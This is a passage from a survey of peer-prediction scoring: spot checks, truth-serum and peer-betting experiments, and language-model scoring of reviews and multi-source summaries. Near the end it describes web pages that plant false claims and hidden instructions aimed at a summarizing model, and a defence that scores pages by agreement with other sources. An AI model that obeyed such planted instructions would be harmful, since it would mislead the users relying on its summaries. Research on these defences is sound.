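Gao and colleagues then suppose the designer can get trusted marks for some of the essays, for example from a teaching assistant. In their model, a grader who reads carefully gets a signal about quality. All graders also see, without effort, the same signal unrelated to quality. With probability p, the designer checks a report against the assistant's mark and pays for agreement. For unchecked reports, he pays either a peer-prediction score or a flat amount.

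In the example above with quality and length, suppose the assistant is always right and the designer scores agreement with her by the same rule as agreement with a peer. Suppose also that the effort of careful reading is equivalent to losing 0.05 from a grader's score. When the designer checks a report, a careful grader averages 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20 and one who goes by length averages zero. If unchecked reports earn a flat payment and the designer checks a fraction p of reports, careful reading is worth the effort when 0.20p exceeds 0.05. The designer therefore has to check more than 25% of the reports, and careful grading is then the best choice whatever the other graders do.

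If he uses the peer score for unchecked reports, careful graders average

0.20p + 0.08(1 − p) − 0.05,

while graders who all go by length average 0.50(1 − p). Careful grading pays more only if he checks over 76% of the reports. Going by length remains an equilibrium until he checks about 79%. The peer score gives each grader a reason to stay with the group, so the checks have to outweigh that reason as well as the cost of reading.

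Gao and colleagues prove a general version of this comparison. It applies whenever reporting the low-effort signal is an equilibrium that pays everyone at least as much as honesty when effort is free and there are no checks. Making honesty the best-paying equilibrium with peer scores then takes at least as many checks as making it a dominant strategy with a flat payment.

They show that this covers every universal mechanism they knew of. Their list includes payment for agreement, Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment, correlated agreement, the robust truth serum for small groups and the mechanisms of Radanovic and Faltings. It leaves out the original mechanism, which requires a known prior, and the Bayesian truth serum, which requires a very large group. The proof assumes that the low-effort signal takes each possible value equally often. Graders could construct such a signal from almost any text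 by applying a fixed formula to its letters.

The comparison requires the peer score to do more than make honesty an equilibrium. In the example with quality and length, honesty is an equilibrium without any checks, because careful reading raises a grader's score by 0.08 and costs only 0.05. With a flat payment, 25% of reports must be checked to make honesty an equilibrium. Whether peer scores save or waste checks therefore depends on whether graders settle on the honest equilibrium or the better-paid one. Gao and colleagues' proof guards against the second possibility but cannot show how likely it is.

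### Designs that break the symmetry

Treating graders differently from one another can prevent them from settling on length. Gao and colleagues describe a design by de Alfaro and co-authors that arranges students in a tree. The designer checks the students at the top against trusted marks and rewards everyone below by peer prediction. If the checks make the top layer honest, honesty becomes the best choice for each layer below in turn, which makes it the only equilibrium. The design requires each student to know which layer she is in.

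In the example, this works against length but not against writing. A student whose peers judge quality earns nothing by grading on length, but she earns 0.096 by grading on the writing. Even checking every report would not help with writing, because a student's impression of it matches the true quality of 74% of the essays, while her own opinion of the quality matches only 70%. Gao and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that a reporter who knows she will be checked prefers to do the work.

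Kong and Schoenebeck solve this by paying for what a report adds to the low-effort signals. Graders report their opinion of an essay's quality and their impressions of its writing and length. To score the opinions of quality, the designer compares only essays with the same low-effort signals. Among essays of equal length, a grader who goes by length always gives the same answer, so she scores zero. Among essays whose writing a peer rated the same, a grader who judges quality scores 0.062 and one who goes by writing scores 0.035. Without this restriction, going by writing paid more.

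The general formula adds up one payment for each kind of signal m:

Σₘ αₘ × I(her reports; peer's signal m | peer's cheaper signals),

where I is mutual information and αₘ is a weight that the designer chooses. The bar means that the designer counts only information beyond what the peer's cheaper signals already reveal. If he instead paid for all the information together, a careful reader would earn 0.931 and a grader who looked only at length and writing would earn 0.919, almost 99% as much. For the quality signal alone, given the other two, the amounts are 0.0115 and 0.0041.

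Because 0.0115 is so small, the weight on it has to be large. Kong and Schoenebeck calculate the weights that minimize the total payment to ten graders. Judging quality costs two of them 5 each and the other eight 10 each. The weight on quality is about 424 and the weight on writing is 0.56. The two graders with the lower cost then earn about 5 each and judge quality, while the other eight do not find it worthwhile. The mechanism needs at least two graders who judge quality, because it compares each one's report with another's.

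The method assumes that people who do more work also know what those who do less would say. Kong and Schoenebeck illustrate this with the question of which US state is closest to Africa. Most people guess Florida, and someone who knows that the answer is Maine probably expects that guess. The designer also has to know which signals take little effort, or learn this from a large number of questions. He could collect low-effort signals from graders who get only 15 seconds per essay, or have a machine-learning system produce them. But if graders agree to grade by something like the third letter of an essay's third word, as Kong and Schoenebeck acknowledge, a careful reader outside the agreement won't know what to report as the low-effort signal.

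### How many checks a peer score replaces

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Spot Check Equivalence*, dispute the conclusion that peer prediction makes things worse. They object that Gao and colleagues fix the payment for a checked report in advance. In the example above, multiplying that payment by ten lowers the share of reports that must be checked from 25% to 2.5% with a flat payment and from 76% to 19% with peer scores. The number of checks therefore means little by itself if the designer can offer larger rewards. Gao and colleagues, however, have in mind settings where the reward is a grade or a badge, and a grade cannot rise without limit.

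Xu and colleagues also point out that Gao and colleagues add up payments task by task, while a tournament that pays people by rank often motivates effort more cheaply. The prize a tournament needs depends on how clearly extra effort shows in a person's score. They measure this by sensitivity, the rise in the average score per unit of extra effort, divided by the score's standard deviation. In their two-person example, halving the sensitivity doubles the prize required, unless the prize is already so large that it only has to compensate people for their effort.

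The spot-check equivalence of a peer score is the share of tasks that a designer with access to the truth would have to check to get an equally good score. An equivalence of 0 means the peer score is no better than paying at random, and 1 means it is as good as checking everything. If the designer has trusted answers for a test set, he can estimate the equivalence from the correlation between people's scores and the quality of their work. Otherwise, he can deliberately spoil some reports and see how far the scores fall. Xu and colleagues prove that this correlation and the sensitivity to spoiled reports rank peer scores the same way if scores and quality follow normal distributions and the group is very large.

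In the simulation, 50 workers each labelled 50 of 500 tasks, with four possible answers and five workers per task. The accuracy of full-effort workers came from data on a real crowdsourcing task. At an effort level of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, simple payment for agreement and the peer truth serum, which pays more for agreement on rarer answers, both did better than checking 60% of the tasks. Correlated agreement and two versions of mutual information did about as well as checking slightly under 50%. Kong's determinant mechanism did poorly because its scores are so noisy.

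Simple payment for agreement does well here partly because Xu and colleagues assume that workers report their signals honestly, although this payment often gives them no reason to. All the peer scores become much less useful when effort is low, because each worker is then scored against peers who are mostly guessing. Giving each worker more tasks helps correlated agreement and mutual information, which have to estimate how reports are related, but makes no difference to the two simpler payments.

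The simulated workers also had no signal they could agree on without effort, since a worker who made no effort answered at random. In Gao and colleagues' model, workers who make no effort all see the same thing. Xu and colleagues calculate that the same kinds of scores have a spot-check equivalence of zero under that model. They accept that this may be a very strong criticism of peer prediction in practice. Their example is people who label language models' answers and find it much easier to judge whether an answer sounds authoritative than whether it is true.

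## Experiments with human respondents

The proofs in the earlier sections assume that reporters can tell which answer pays best and that they expect the others to be honest. Experiments can test whether people understand the payments, whether the payments make them more honest, and whether the designer gets better data. The last is hard to test because peer prediction is meant for questions whose answers nobody can check. Experimenters therefore usually assign the signals or ask questions where they can recognize at least some lies.

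### A game about Halloween sweets

*Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues) reports a 2014 experiment on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Players imagined a group of children visiting one of two equally likely houses. At one house 20% of the sweets are M&M's, at the other 70%, and the rest are gummy bears. Each child secretly receives one sweet and tells a clown which kind it was, and the clown pays each child according to what all of them claim. Each group of three or four players repeated this for 20 or 30 rounds, and after each round players saw a summary of the others' claims. Each player earned $1 plus a bonus equal to their average reward per round. Of those who attempted the entry quiz, 79% passed, and 1,988 people took part in the experiment.

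In the first version, two players who both claimed M&M's got $1.50 each, and two who both claimed gummy bears got $1.20. Players who disagreed got $0.10 or $0.30. Honest players would average $0.91. A player with honest peers would lose about $0.25 per round by lying about an M&M and $0.33 by lying about a gummy bear. Even so, the share of games in which everyone always claimed M&M's rose from 8% to about 46%, and only 5% ended with everyone honest.

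The small groups made this easy, because the clown compared each player with one of only two others, chosen at random. If one of those two always claimed M&M's, a player who received a gummy bear had to expect a claim of M&M's with probability 0.67. Above 0.48, she does better to claim M&M's too. One player who always claimed M&M's was therefore enough to make honesty unprofitable for the other two, and they could notice her from the summaries.

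Gao and colleagues then paid $1.50 for either kind of agreement, hoping that players who couldn't talk would fail to settle on one. Instead, players settled on gummy bears in 36% of the games. Gummy bears are slightly more common, at 55% of all sweets, and players said in the exit survey that they had coordinated on them for this reason. The payments also favour that choice. In a large population of otherwise honest players, honesty is no longer the most profitable strategy once 15% always claim gummy bears, compared with 25% for M&M's.

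Two further versions compared each player with three others, using payments like those Jurca and Faltings had designed to discourage constant answers. In one, unanimous claims were no longer an equilibrium. In the other, unanimous claims paid $0.15, while honesty paid $0.50 on average. A last group received a fixed $0.90 per round.

| Payment | Players honest throughout | Games that ended with everyone honest | Games that ended in the main constant pattern |
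|---|---|---|---|
| Most for agreeing on M&M's | 15% | 5% | about 46% |
| Same for either agreement | – | under 4% | 36% |
| Unanimity not an equilibrium | 20% | 0 | under 5% |
| Unanimity poorly paid | 16% | 0 | under 2% |
| Fixed payment | 67% | – | – |

The redesigned payments stopped players from settling on one answer but did not make them honest. Under the third version, more than half the players used a strategy close to tossing a coin, perhaps because they could not make sense of a payment table with eight entries. Passing the quiz showed that they understood the rules, but they may still have been unable to find a good strategy.

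The comparison with fixed pay is flawed because the players on fixed pay also played alone and saw nobody else's claims, so more than the pay differed. Kong and colleagues add that reporting a sweet takes almost no effort, and that players saw only the payoffs, whereas a real surveyor would tell people that honesty is a good strategy if others are honest too. Gao and colleagues had instead deliberately told players that they could claim either sweet, because workers on Mechanical Turk tend to fear punishment for misreporting. They concluded that peer prediction may do harm when answering honestly takes no more effort than answering strategically, and left open how it performs when honest answers take effort.

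### Recognizing things that do not exist

In *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, Weaver and Prelec (2013) caught some false survey answers by including made-up items. They asked people which brands, historical names, scientific terms and other items they recognized. A third of the items were made up, and Weaver and Prelec estimated dishonesty by how often people claimed to recognize them. Respondents also predicted how many others would claim to recognize each item, as the truth serum requires.

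In the first experiment, 133 people answered in university laboratories. Those in the truth-serum groups were told that the third with the highest scores would win $25 each. In the other groups, a randomly chosen third won the same amount. In half the groups of each kind, people also earned 10 cents for every item they claimed to recognize. In the second experiment, 117 students answered online. Truth-serum scores were paid item by item, and the bonus for claiming to recognize an item rose to 25 cents.

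| Share of items recognized | No truth serum | No truth serum, bonus for claims | Truth serum | Truth serum, bonus for claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real items, first experiment | 58% | 71% | 57% | 57% |
| Fake items, first experiment | 20% | 42% | 14% | 14% |
| Real items, second experiment | 58% | 77% | 54% | 56% |
| Fake items, second experiment | 24% | 55% | 13% | 16% |

The truth serum removed most of the exaggeration that the bonus had caused, and it also reduced false claims when there was no bonus. It hardly lowered recognition of real items, so respondents had not simply become reluctant to say yes. Some of the improvement probably came from respondents taking more care rather than being more honest, because those in the truth-serum groups of the first experiment spent almost a minute longer on the survey. False claims persisted for a few fake items. More than half the respondents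 in the second experiment's plain truth-serum group still claimed to know the grammatical term "interjunction", presumably because they took it for "interjection".

The respondents had not seen the scoring formula. The instructions said that an MIT professor had recently invented the scoring method, that it had appeared in *Science*, and that people who tell the truth score higher. In the first experiment, respondents saw no scores until the end, so these instructions alone could have produced the effect. In the second, they saw after each item what either answer would have earned. Among those who also had a bonus that gave them a reason to make false claims, such claims fell by about 18 percentage points over the 60 items, which suggests that they learned from the payments.

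In a third experiment, Weaver and Prelec dropped the announcement and told 27 people only that their earnings would depend on their own responses and those of people who had taken the survey before. These participants claimed to recognize 19% of the fakes over the whole survey, compared with 24% and 13% for the corresponding groups in the second experiment. In the last quarter of the survey, their rate was the lowest of the three, but it was significantly lower only than the rate of the group without the truth serum.

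This is the best evidence that the payments work without the announcement, but the sample is small and the payments were unusual. Weaver and Prelec did not ask this group for predictions. They paid a fixed amount for each answer, taken from the final scores of the second experiment, whose participants had mostly been honest. The new group learned that honest answers earned more, but the experiment doesn't show that a group scored against its own members' answers would become honest without any explanation.

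Some scores from the first experiment suggest that it might not. Weaver and Prelec also calculated the scores the truth serum would have given people who earned a bonus for each claim and had no truth-serum incentive. In that group, claiming to recognize a fake scored +0.23 on average and denying it scored +0.08. Many people exaggerated and few expected others to, so false claims were surprisingly common. In the truth-serum group without a bonus, the same claim scored −0.99. Whether a lie scores badly depends on how everyone else answers, as the theory predicts.

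In a fourth experiment, Weaver and Prelec compared the truth serum with a signed oath to tell the truth. All 70 participants earned 15 cents for each item they claimed to recognize. Those under oath claimed to know 52% of the fake items, while those who received truth-serum payments claimed to know 21%. Because no group had neither the oath nor the truth serum, the experiment does not show whether the oath had any effect.

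The last experiment used a different benchmark, a binding vote. Participants voted on whether each of them should give $4 to the National Endowment for the Arts, the US government's arts-funding agency. When the vote was binding, 44% were in favour, compared with 76% when it was hypothetical. Economists often find this bias when they ask people what they would pay for public goods. With truth-serum payments, support in the hypothetical vote fell to 47%, or 50% among people who had practised with the scoring first. Weaver and Prelec conclude that the bias disappeared, but with 114 people in four groups, the estimates are too rough to rule out a remaining bias of 20 points.

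### Psychologists on their own research

A larger survey used the truth serum to ask academic psychologists at major US universities about behavior they had reason to hide. It asked whether they had engaged in ten questionable research practices, from not reporting all of a study's measures to falsifying data. Of 5,964 people invited, 2,155 responded. Because the survey was anonymous, the researchers could not pay respondents by score. Instead, they donated to a charity of each respondent's choice and told the truth-serum group that more truthful answers would lead to a larger donation.

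| Practice admitted | Fixed donation | Truth-serum donation |
|---|---|---|
| Not reporting all measures | 63.4% | 66.5% |
| Not reporting all conditions of a study | 27.7% | 27.4% |
| Presenting an unexpected finding as predicted | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| Stopping data collection early after getting the desired result | 15.6% | 22.5% |
| Falsifying data | 0.6% | 1.7% |

Only the differences for unexpected findings and early stopping were statistically significant after a correction for testing ten practices. The odds of admitting to falsified data rose by a factor of 2.75, but so few people admitted to it that this could be chance. The effect tended to be larger for practices that respondents considered harder to defend, as one would expect if the incentive overcame a reluctance to confess. This pattern was much weaker when the researchers left out falsified data.

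Nobody knows how many of these psychologists had engaged in these practices. The survey shows that the incentive changed answers, but the claim that it made them more honest assumes that people hide such practices and rarely invent them. This assumption is plausible for fraud but less so for practices that many respondents thought acceptable, where the promise of a larger donation for truthfulness might also have prompted them to count borderline cases.

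The respondents could follow a link to the article in *Science*, but the survey did not explain the scoring. Baillon and colleagues call this approach the "intimidation method" and note that Frank, Cebrian, Pickard and Rahwan (2017) also used it, in a study that aimed for larger samples than earlier truth-serum research. The method does not show whether the scoring formula matters. If the announcement alone changes how people answer, a designer would get the same answers by making it and paying at random, at least until respondents found out.

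### Bets that respondents can follow

Baillon and colleagues designed peer betting partly to avoid this problem. Respondents see the payment rule and can work out what they could win. In the first of two experiments, 210 students in the United States played ten rounds, guessing in each which of two boxes of coloured balls the computer had selected. Before each guess, they could see one ball drawn from the selected box if they first counted the zeroes in a grid of digits. One group received a fixed fee. A second group won 20 pence for each right guess and lost 20 pence for each wrong one, which was possible because the experimenters knew the answer. Members of a third group won if more people than expected picked the same box as they did, and lost if fewer did.

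Peer betting raised the share of rounds in which people did the counting by 14 to 16 percentage points over the fixed fee, with a margin of error of about 11 points. Payment for correct guesses raised it by 23 points, so the bets achieved nearly two-thirds of the increase the designer could have achieved by checking the truth. People who had seen a ball nearly always guessed accordingly, even on the fixed fee, so this experiment tested effort and not honesty. As a group, those who skipped the counting chose each box about as often as the expected share suggested, although all picking the same box was also an equilibrium.

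The second experiment was a health survey of students in the United Kingdom in autumn 2020. It asked whether, in the past week, they had been in any of eight situations that the Covid-19 guidance advised against, such as standing less than two metres from the next person in a queue. Respondents in the betting group won if their answer was more common than in the previous week's survey. They were about 10 percentage points more likely than those on a fixed fee to admit to a given situation in the first week of betting, and 8 to 9 points more likely in the second. Another group saw the previous week's figures but placed no bets, and its answers did not differ significantly from those of the group that saw no figures.

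The first of these results has an alternative explanation. The figures for that week's bets came from a survey that paid everyone a flat fee, so anyone who expected betting to make the others more candid had a reason to bet on "true" regardless of her own week. In the second week, the figures came from people who had been betting, which removed most of that reason, yet the effect was nearly as large.

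Peer betting made no difference in a parallel version of the survey, which asked about situations that had occurred at least twice. Baillon and colleagues suggest that people find it harder to blame others for a repeated lapse, so the bets were too small to overcome their reluctance to admit it. They also timed the answers to see whether betting made people try harder to remember. Bettors took longer than the other groups in the first week, but in the second week they were no slower than people who had only seen the earlier figures.

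Explaining the incentives clearly can also make reports less accurate. *Belief Elicitation*, by Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, studied a scoring rule that pays in chances of winning a prize, much like the lottery that Miller and colleagues had suggested for risk-averse raters. Participants were asked to report a probability that the experimenters had already told them, so the experimenters could see every misreport. Clear information about the incentives led to error rates above 40%. Peer betting may avoid this problem because a respondent only has to choose a side, but no experiment has directly compared the two forms of explanation.

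### Whether high scores go to good reporters

A designer may also want to use the scores to decide whom to hire again or which student deserves a better mark. The scores then need measurement integrity, meaning that people who give better reports receive higher scores. Honest equilibria do not guarantee this, because their incentives hold only on average and one person's score depends heavily on luck.

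In the running example, under Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment, an honest rater averages 0.08 per round and one who always says h averages zero, but each round pays −1, 0 or 1. If both are scored against honest peers, the designer needs about 400 independent rounds before the honest rater is 95% likely to have the higher total. The payment can motivate a rater who thinks about her average earnings long before the designer has enough rounds to tell whether she is honest.

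In Weaver and Prelec's second experiment, the total scores of respondents who received truth-serum payments and no bonus correlated at −0.60 with the share of fakes they claimed to recognize, and at 0.69 with how well they told real items from fake ones. Three respondents scored far below everyone else. One of them claimed to know a film that never reached US cinemas but not to know *The Big Lebowski*. Total scores over 60 items could identify careless respondents, but a low score on a single item is weak evidence that someone lied.

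Liu, Wang and Chen (2023), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, tested peer-based scores on 14 sets of human probability forecasts. The outcomes were known by then, so they could compare each score with the one the forecaster would have earned against the truth. Their surrogate scores, which correct for errors in peers' reports, reflected forecasters' true accuracy better than the other peer-based scores they tried. The forecasters had not been paid by these rules and had no reason to exploit them, so the study tested only how well the scores measure accuracy.

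Shnayder and Parkes, in *Practical Peer Prediction for Peer Assessment*, simulated several mechanisms on three million peer assessments from the edX course platform. They compared how much the scores varied, since a poor score caused by bad luck is unfair to the student, who learns little from it. They also examined what happens when students coordinate on signals that contain little information. Such simulations use realistic data, but the experimenter decides how the simulated students respond to the payments.

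### Why the results conflict

In both *Trick or Treat* and Weaver and Prelec's second experiment, people learned after every answer what they had earned. Players of the Halloween game in *Trick or Treat* became less honest over time, while Weaver and Prelec's survey respondents who had a bonus that tempted them to lie became more honest.

One reason is probably that players and survey respondents were scored against different people. A player in the game faced two or three people whose claims she could watch and influence. Once they had settled on claiming the same sweet, her own sweet did not help her predict their next claims. A survey respondent was scored against everyone in her group who had answered the item before her, beginning with ten volunteers who had no financial reason to exaggerate. Claiming to recognize an item usually earned money if the item was real and lost money if it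 was fake, so giving the same answer every time did not do well. Her best guide to whether an item was real was whether she recognized it.

The experiments also began from different levels of honesty. Two-thirds of the players on fixed pay never lied about their sweets, since they had nothing to gain by it, and peer payments gave them a reason to start. In the surveys, people were already overstating what they knew or playing down what they had done, so the incentive had some dishonesty to remove. Survey respondents had also usually heard that honesty pays, whereas the players had heard that any claim was acceptable. None of these experiments varied the three factors separately. Matching players with new partners in every round, as Gao and colleagues proposed, would help by preventing them from building up an agreement.

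The evidence on hypothetical donations also conflicts. According to Weaver and Prelec, an earlier study by Barrage and Lee found that the truth serum reduced people's overstatement but eliminated it only when they had first seen a demonstration of the scoring. In Weaver and Prelec's own vote, the demonstration made no visible difference. They suspect that the instructions caused the discrepancy, but with fewer than 30 people per group, it could also have arisen by chance.

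## Scoring written text with a language model

The mechanisms described so far handle answers that are numbers or come from a short list. The original mechanism looks up each report in a table of joint probabilities, the truth serum requires reporters to predict the share of each answer, and multi-task mechanisms count how often each pair of answers occurs. None of this works for written reviews, because nearly every review is unique. The designer could ask for star ratings instead, but would lose the arguments behind them, which journal editors often rely on more than the ratings.

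*Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) replaces the table with a language model, which calculates the probability of each next token (a word or part of a word) given the text before it. If the designer gives the model one reviewer's text, it can therefore assign a probability to whatever a second reviewer wrote. The designer can then use Miller and colleagues' original mechanism without knowing the prior himself.

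### The score and its guarantee

To score a review x against a peer's review y, the designer shows x to the scoring model and asks it to review the same paper. He then makes it go through y token by token and records the probability it gives to each one. The reporter's score is the logarithm of the probability of the whole text:

ln Pr(y | x) = Σₖ ln Pr(yₖ | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁).

A review that points out a gap in a proof makes a peer's complaint about that proof more likely, so it tends to score higher than one that only says the methods lack rigour.

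The guarantee assumes that the peer is careful and honest, and that for every honest review, the scoring model's forecast of the peer's review has a Kullback–Leibler divergence of at most ε from the true distribution. An honest reporter then loses at most ε on average compared with a perfect forecast. Since the logarithmic rule is proper, no lie can beat a perfect forecast on average, so she can gain at most ε by lying.

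Careful reading also scores higher than skimming, by at least the information it adds about the peer's review, minus ε. The designer can scale up the scores to make up for the extra effort, as in the original mechanism, but this also multiplies the possible gain from lying. Inaccurate forecasts therefore do the most harm when careful reading takes a lot of effort or adds little information.

### When the forecast is wrong

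In the running example, an inaccurate scoring model can make lying score higher than honesty. Suppose that after a bad review, l, the model underestimates the chance that the peer reports h, putting it at 30% when the correct figure is 53.6%. Its forecast after a report of h is correct. The error ε is then 0.12, and a rater who saw l expects a score of −0.81 from honesty and −0.76 from reporting h, so she hides her bad experience.

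Lu and colleagues call their assumption strong and do not estimate ε. That would require knowing the distribution of all the reviews people might write about a paper, and their conference data contain only about three per paper. Small forecast errors also add up over a long text. An average error of 0.05 per token comes to 10 for a 200-token review, which is more than most of the differences between good and poor reviews in their experiments.

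An error that large would make the guarantee almost useless, but the guarantee covers the worst case. Some errors, such as misjudging how reviewers usually phrase things, probably lower every score by about the same amount and so don't change which report scores best. We can't tell from the theory how much of the error is harmless in this way.

### Keeping style and summaries out of the score

Two reviews of the same paper share its topic, its technical terms and often a summary of its contents. A reviewer can supply all of these without judging the paper. Lu and colleagues remove them in two ways. They have a language model rewrite each review in a standard format that leaves out summaries and personal style. In a second version of the mechanism, they also give the scoring model a synopsis θ, such as the paper's abstract, and pay ln Pr(y | x, θ). A reviewer who only restates the abstract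 then adds nothing to the forecast.

If skimming reveals only what is in the synopsis, a skimmer does no better than someone who hasn't looked at the paper. Careful reading keeps the same guaranteed lead over skimming as in the first version, and that lead should be easier to detect because shared vocabulary no longer adds noise to the scores.

Some commercial models don't provide token probabilities. For these, Lu and colleagues split the peer's review into separate judgments and ask the model how strongly the reporter's review contradicts or supports each one, on a scale from −3 to 3. They use the sum of these ratings in place of the increase in log-probability. This method is cruder, because it treats the judgments as independent and ignores any that the peer could have made but didn't.

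### Tests on restaurant and conference reviews

The experiments involved no payments. Lu and colleagues took pairs of existing reviews, made one worse and checked whether its score fell. They used 198,444 Yelp reviews of 1,000 restaurants, and 911 reviews of 300 papers submitted to ICLR 2020, a machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews. They chose that year because few reviewers used language models then. Meta's Llama 2 supplied the token probabilities, and OpenAI's GPT-4 rated the judgments.

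The table shows the average fall in score divided by its standard deviation, for the version without a synopsis.

| Change to the review | ICLR, token probabilities | ICLR, ratings of judgments | Yelp, token probabilities | Yelp, ratings of judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace it with a review of something else | 1.01 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| Delete every other sentence | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
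| Delete every other judgment | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

All the falls except the 0.05 are statistically significant, but we can't infer much about a single review from an average. The changes in score roughly follow a normal distribution, so a value of 1.01 means that about 16% of the irrelevant reviews still scored higher than the originals. At 0.07, about 47% of the damaged reviews did. Lu and colleagues suspect that Yelp reviews are harder to predict because they are shorter and more varied. Even so, the text was more useful than the ratings that came with it. When they scored only the ratings, replacing a review gave values of 0.34 for ICLR and 0.09 for Yelp.

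They also replaced human reviews of ICLR papers with reviews that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote when given the paper. The next table shows how much higher the human reviews scored on average. The rows use different scales, so only comparisons within a row are exact.

| Scoring method | Lead over GPT-3.5 | Lead over GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Original text, no synopsis | 8.1 | −0.5 |
| Rewritten text, no synopsis | 10.0 | 2.9 |
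| Original text, with abstract | 13.8 | 12.9 |
| Rewritten text, with abstract | 9.2 | 5.4 |

With the original text and no synopsis, the score did not distinguish GPT-4's reviews from human ones. Adding the abstract separated these two groups, but the two models' reviews scored almost the same, perhaps because the models write in a similar style. The score clearly separated the human reviews and each model's reviews only when it used the rewritten text.

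These differences are also small compared with the noise. With rewritten text and the abstract, a human reviewer would need to review about 20 independent papers to have a 95% chance of a higher total score than GPT-4, or about 135 without the abstract. The experiment assumes that human reviews are better than generated ones, which was more plausible for these older models than for current ones. Lu and colleagues did not test reviewers who deliberately write for the scoring model.

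### Grading generated reviews

Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, use a similar score to grade reviews instead of paying for them. A candidate's review x earns

ln Pr(y | x) − ln Pr(y),

where y is another person's review of the same paper. The second term doesn't depend on x, so it makes no difference to incentives. It matters for grading, because some reviews are easy to predict and would otherwise give every candidate a high score. Averaged over many papers, the difference estimates the mutual information between the candidate's reviews and the other reviews. Qiu and colleagues apply the same formula to models' answers to questions.

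Xu and colleagues first compared the score with an instructor's grades for about 180 student reviews of project proposals. The rank correlation was 0.43, or 0.48 when they gave the scoring model a synopsis. It was only 0.30 when they didn't rewrite the text before scoring it. Asking GPT-4o to grade the reviews directly did slightly better than the score, at 0.54.

They then altered human reviews of 300 ICLR papers from 2023. The table shows the average change in score, in standard deviations. A good grader should lower the score in the first three rows and not raise it in the last three.

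| Change to the review | GPT-4o as grader | Mutual information | Mutual information, given the abstract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete every other sentence | −1.29 | −0.40 | −0.41 |
| Delete every other sentence and let GPT-4o fill the gaps | −0.42 | −0.31 | −0.21 |
| Replace it with a review based only on the abstract | +0.72 | −0.19 | −0.57 |
| Have GPT-4o rephrase it | +0.19 | −0.06 | −0.05 |
| Have Llama 3.1 rephrase it | +0.10 | −0.11 | −0.11 |
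| Add meaningless sentences | +0.11 | −0.06 | −0.07 |

GPT-4o detected missing sentences more reliably than the mutual-information score did. But it graded a model's review based only on the abstract higher than a person's review of the whole paper, and padding raised the grades it gave.

When Xu and colleagues had language models review the ICLR papers, several large models scored above the human average, even when the synopsis was the abstract. Human reviewers scored highest only when the synopsis also included the strengths and weaknesses that the paper's authors had stated. Xu and colleagues suggest that models repeat these points, while human reviewers leave out points that are minor or already in the paper. A score based on predicting another review rewards wide coverage, so a candidate may gain by listing every criticism that a peer might make.

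Xu and colleagues' guarantee resembles the one for payments. If one candidate's reviews are a noisier version of another's, the noisier ones score at most ε higher on average, given enough papers. The paper prints the divergence that defines ε with its two distributions reversed, and in that form it would not bound the loss from a wrong forecast. Xu and colleagues do not measure ε either. They do test whether the ranking depends on the scoring model, and the rankings from the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 have a rank correlation of 0.93. This makes it less likely that the ranking is due to one model's size, but two models from the same family may share errors.

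The score also depends on who wrote the comparison reviews. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that if every reviewer submitted text written by GPT-4o, that model might unfairly receive the highest score.

### Scoring claims instead of wording

Search engines increasingly answer questions with a summary of several web pages, and a page's owner may try to influence the summary with false claims or hidden instructions to the model. Jiang, Feng and Mehta (2025), in *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries*, use peer prediction to decide which pages to include. Their method, Truthful Text Summarization, turns the text back into short answers instead of using token probabilities, which they consider unreliable for comparing such varied and sometimes hostile pages.

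To score a page, a language model summarizes the other pages and splits the summary into claims. It then determines whether each page supports, contradicts or does not address each claim. Because the claims come only from the other pages, the page's owner cannot choose which claims it is scored on. Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment rule, with claims in place of products, then scores the page's agreement with each of the other pages. The final summary uses only pages whose average score reaches a threshold, so the reward is visibility instead of money.

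Let π be the share of claims that are correct, and let η be a page's informativeness, the probability that it supports a correct claim minus the probability that it supports an incorrect one. If two pages address every claim, their expected score is

2π(1 − π) × η₁ × η₂.

With the running example's numbers, this is 2 × 0.25 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.08, the same as before. If a page misreports what its owner found, its η falls, so honest reporting maximizes the expected score as long as the other pages are informative on average.

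But a page's owner cares about the chance of passing the threshold. Jiang and colleagues prove that with enough claims, honest research is nearly the best strategy and strictly better than ignoring the facts. At the threshold of 0.06 used in their experiments, their formula guarantees this only with at least 866 claims, far more than a typical search summary is likely to contain, though fewer may be enough. They also show that if the chance of inclusion rises in a straight line with the score, honesty is a dominant strategy even without many claims.

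They tested the method on 1,100 questions from Natural Questions and 1,299 from ClashEval, two sets of questions with known answers. For each question, a language model wrote seven sources: four reliable ones, one that was correct but very brief, one with a plausible false answer, and one with a false answer and hidden instructions.

| Share of summaries with the correct answer | Natural Questions | ClashEval |
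|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summary | 25.1% | 15.6% |
| Summary of claims that most sources support | 38.6% | 38.4% |
| Truthful Text Summarization | 72.3% | 77.1% |

The test favours the method because five of the seven sources are correct and all five derive from the same reference answer. On the real web, pages that agree may have copied the same mistake, which would violate the assumption that errors on different pages are independent given the truth of a claim. The language model that extracts the stances can also create false agreement by misreading several pages in the same way. Jiang and colleagues assume that it extracts each page's stance correctly, and their guarantee has no term for its errors.

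Another test added four sources that contradicted every claim. Majority scoring rewarded them and ranked the source with hidden instructions above the truthful ones, while the new method scored all four near zero. Sources that all support the same false story would be harder to catch, because their stances would vary together from claim to claim, like the marks of graders who go by essay length. The new method cost about $0.07 per question at commercial prices.

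### Finding workers who submit a model's answers

People paid to label data may also use a language model as a low-effort signal by copying its answers, and a multiple-choice label has no writing style that could reveal the copying. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, cite an estimate that up to 40% of workers on Mechanical Turk used a model for a text-summarizing task. To detect such workers, they have a language model label the same items, group the items by the model's label, and apply correlated agreement separately within each group.

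This works like Kong and Schoenebeck's comparison of equally long essays. When workers mark comments as toxic or harmless, two who copy the same labels from a model score zero. Two who read the comments can score above zero because both may notice the model's mistakes.

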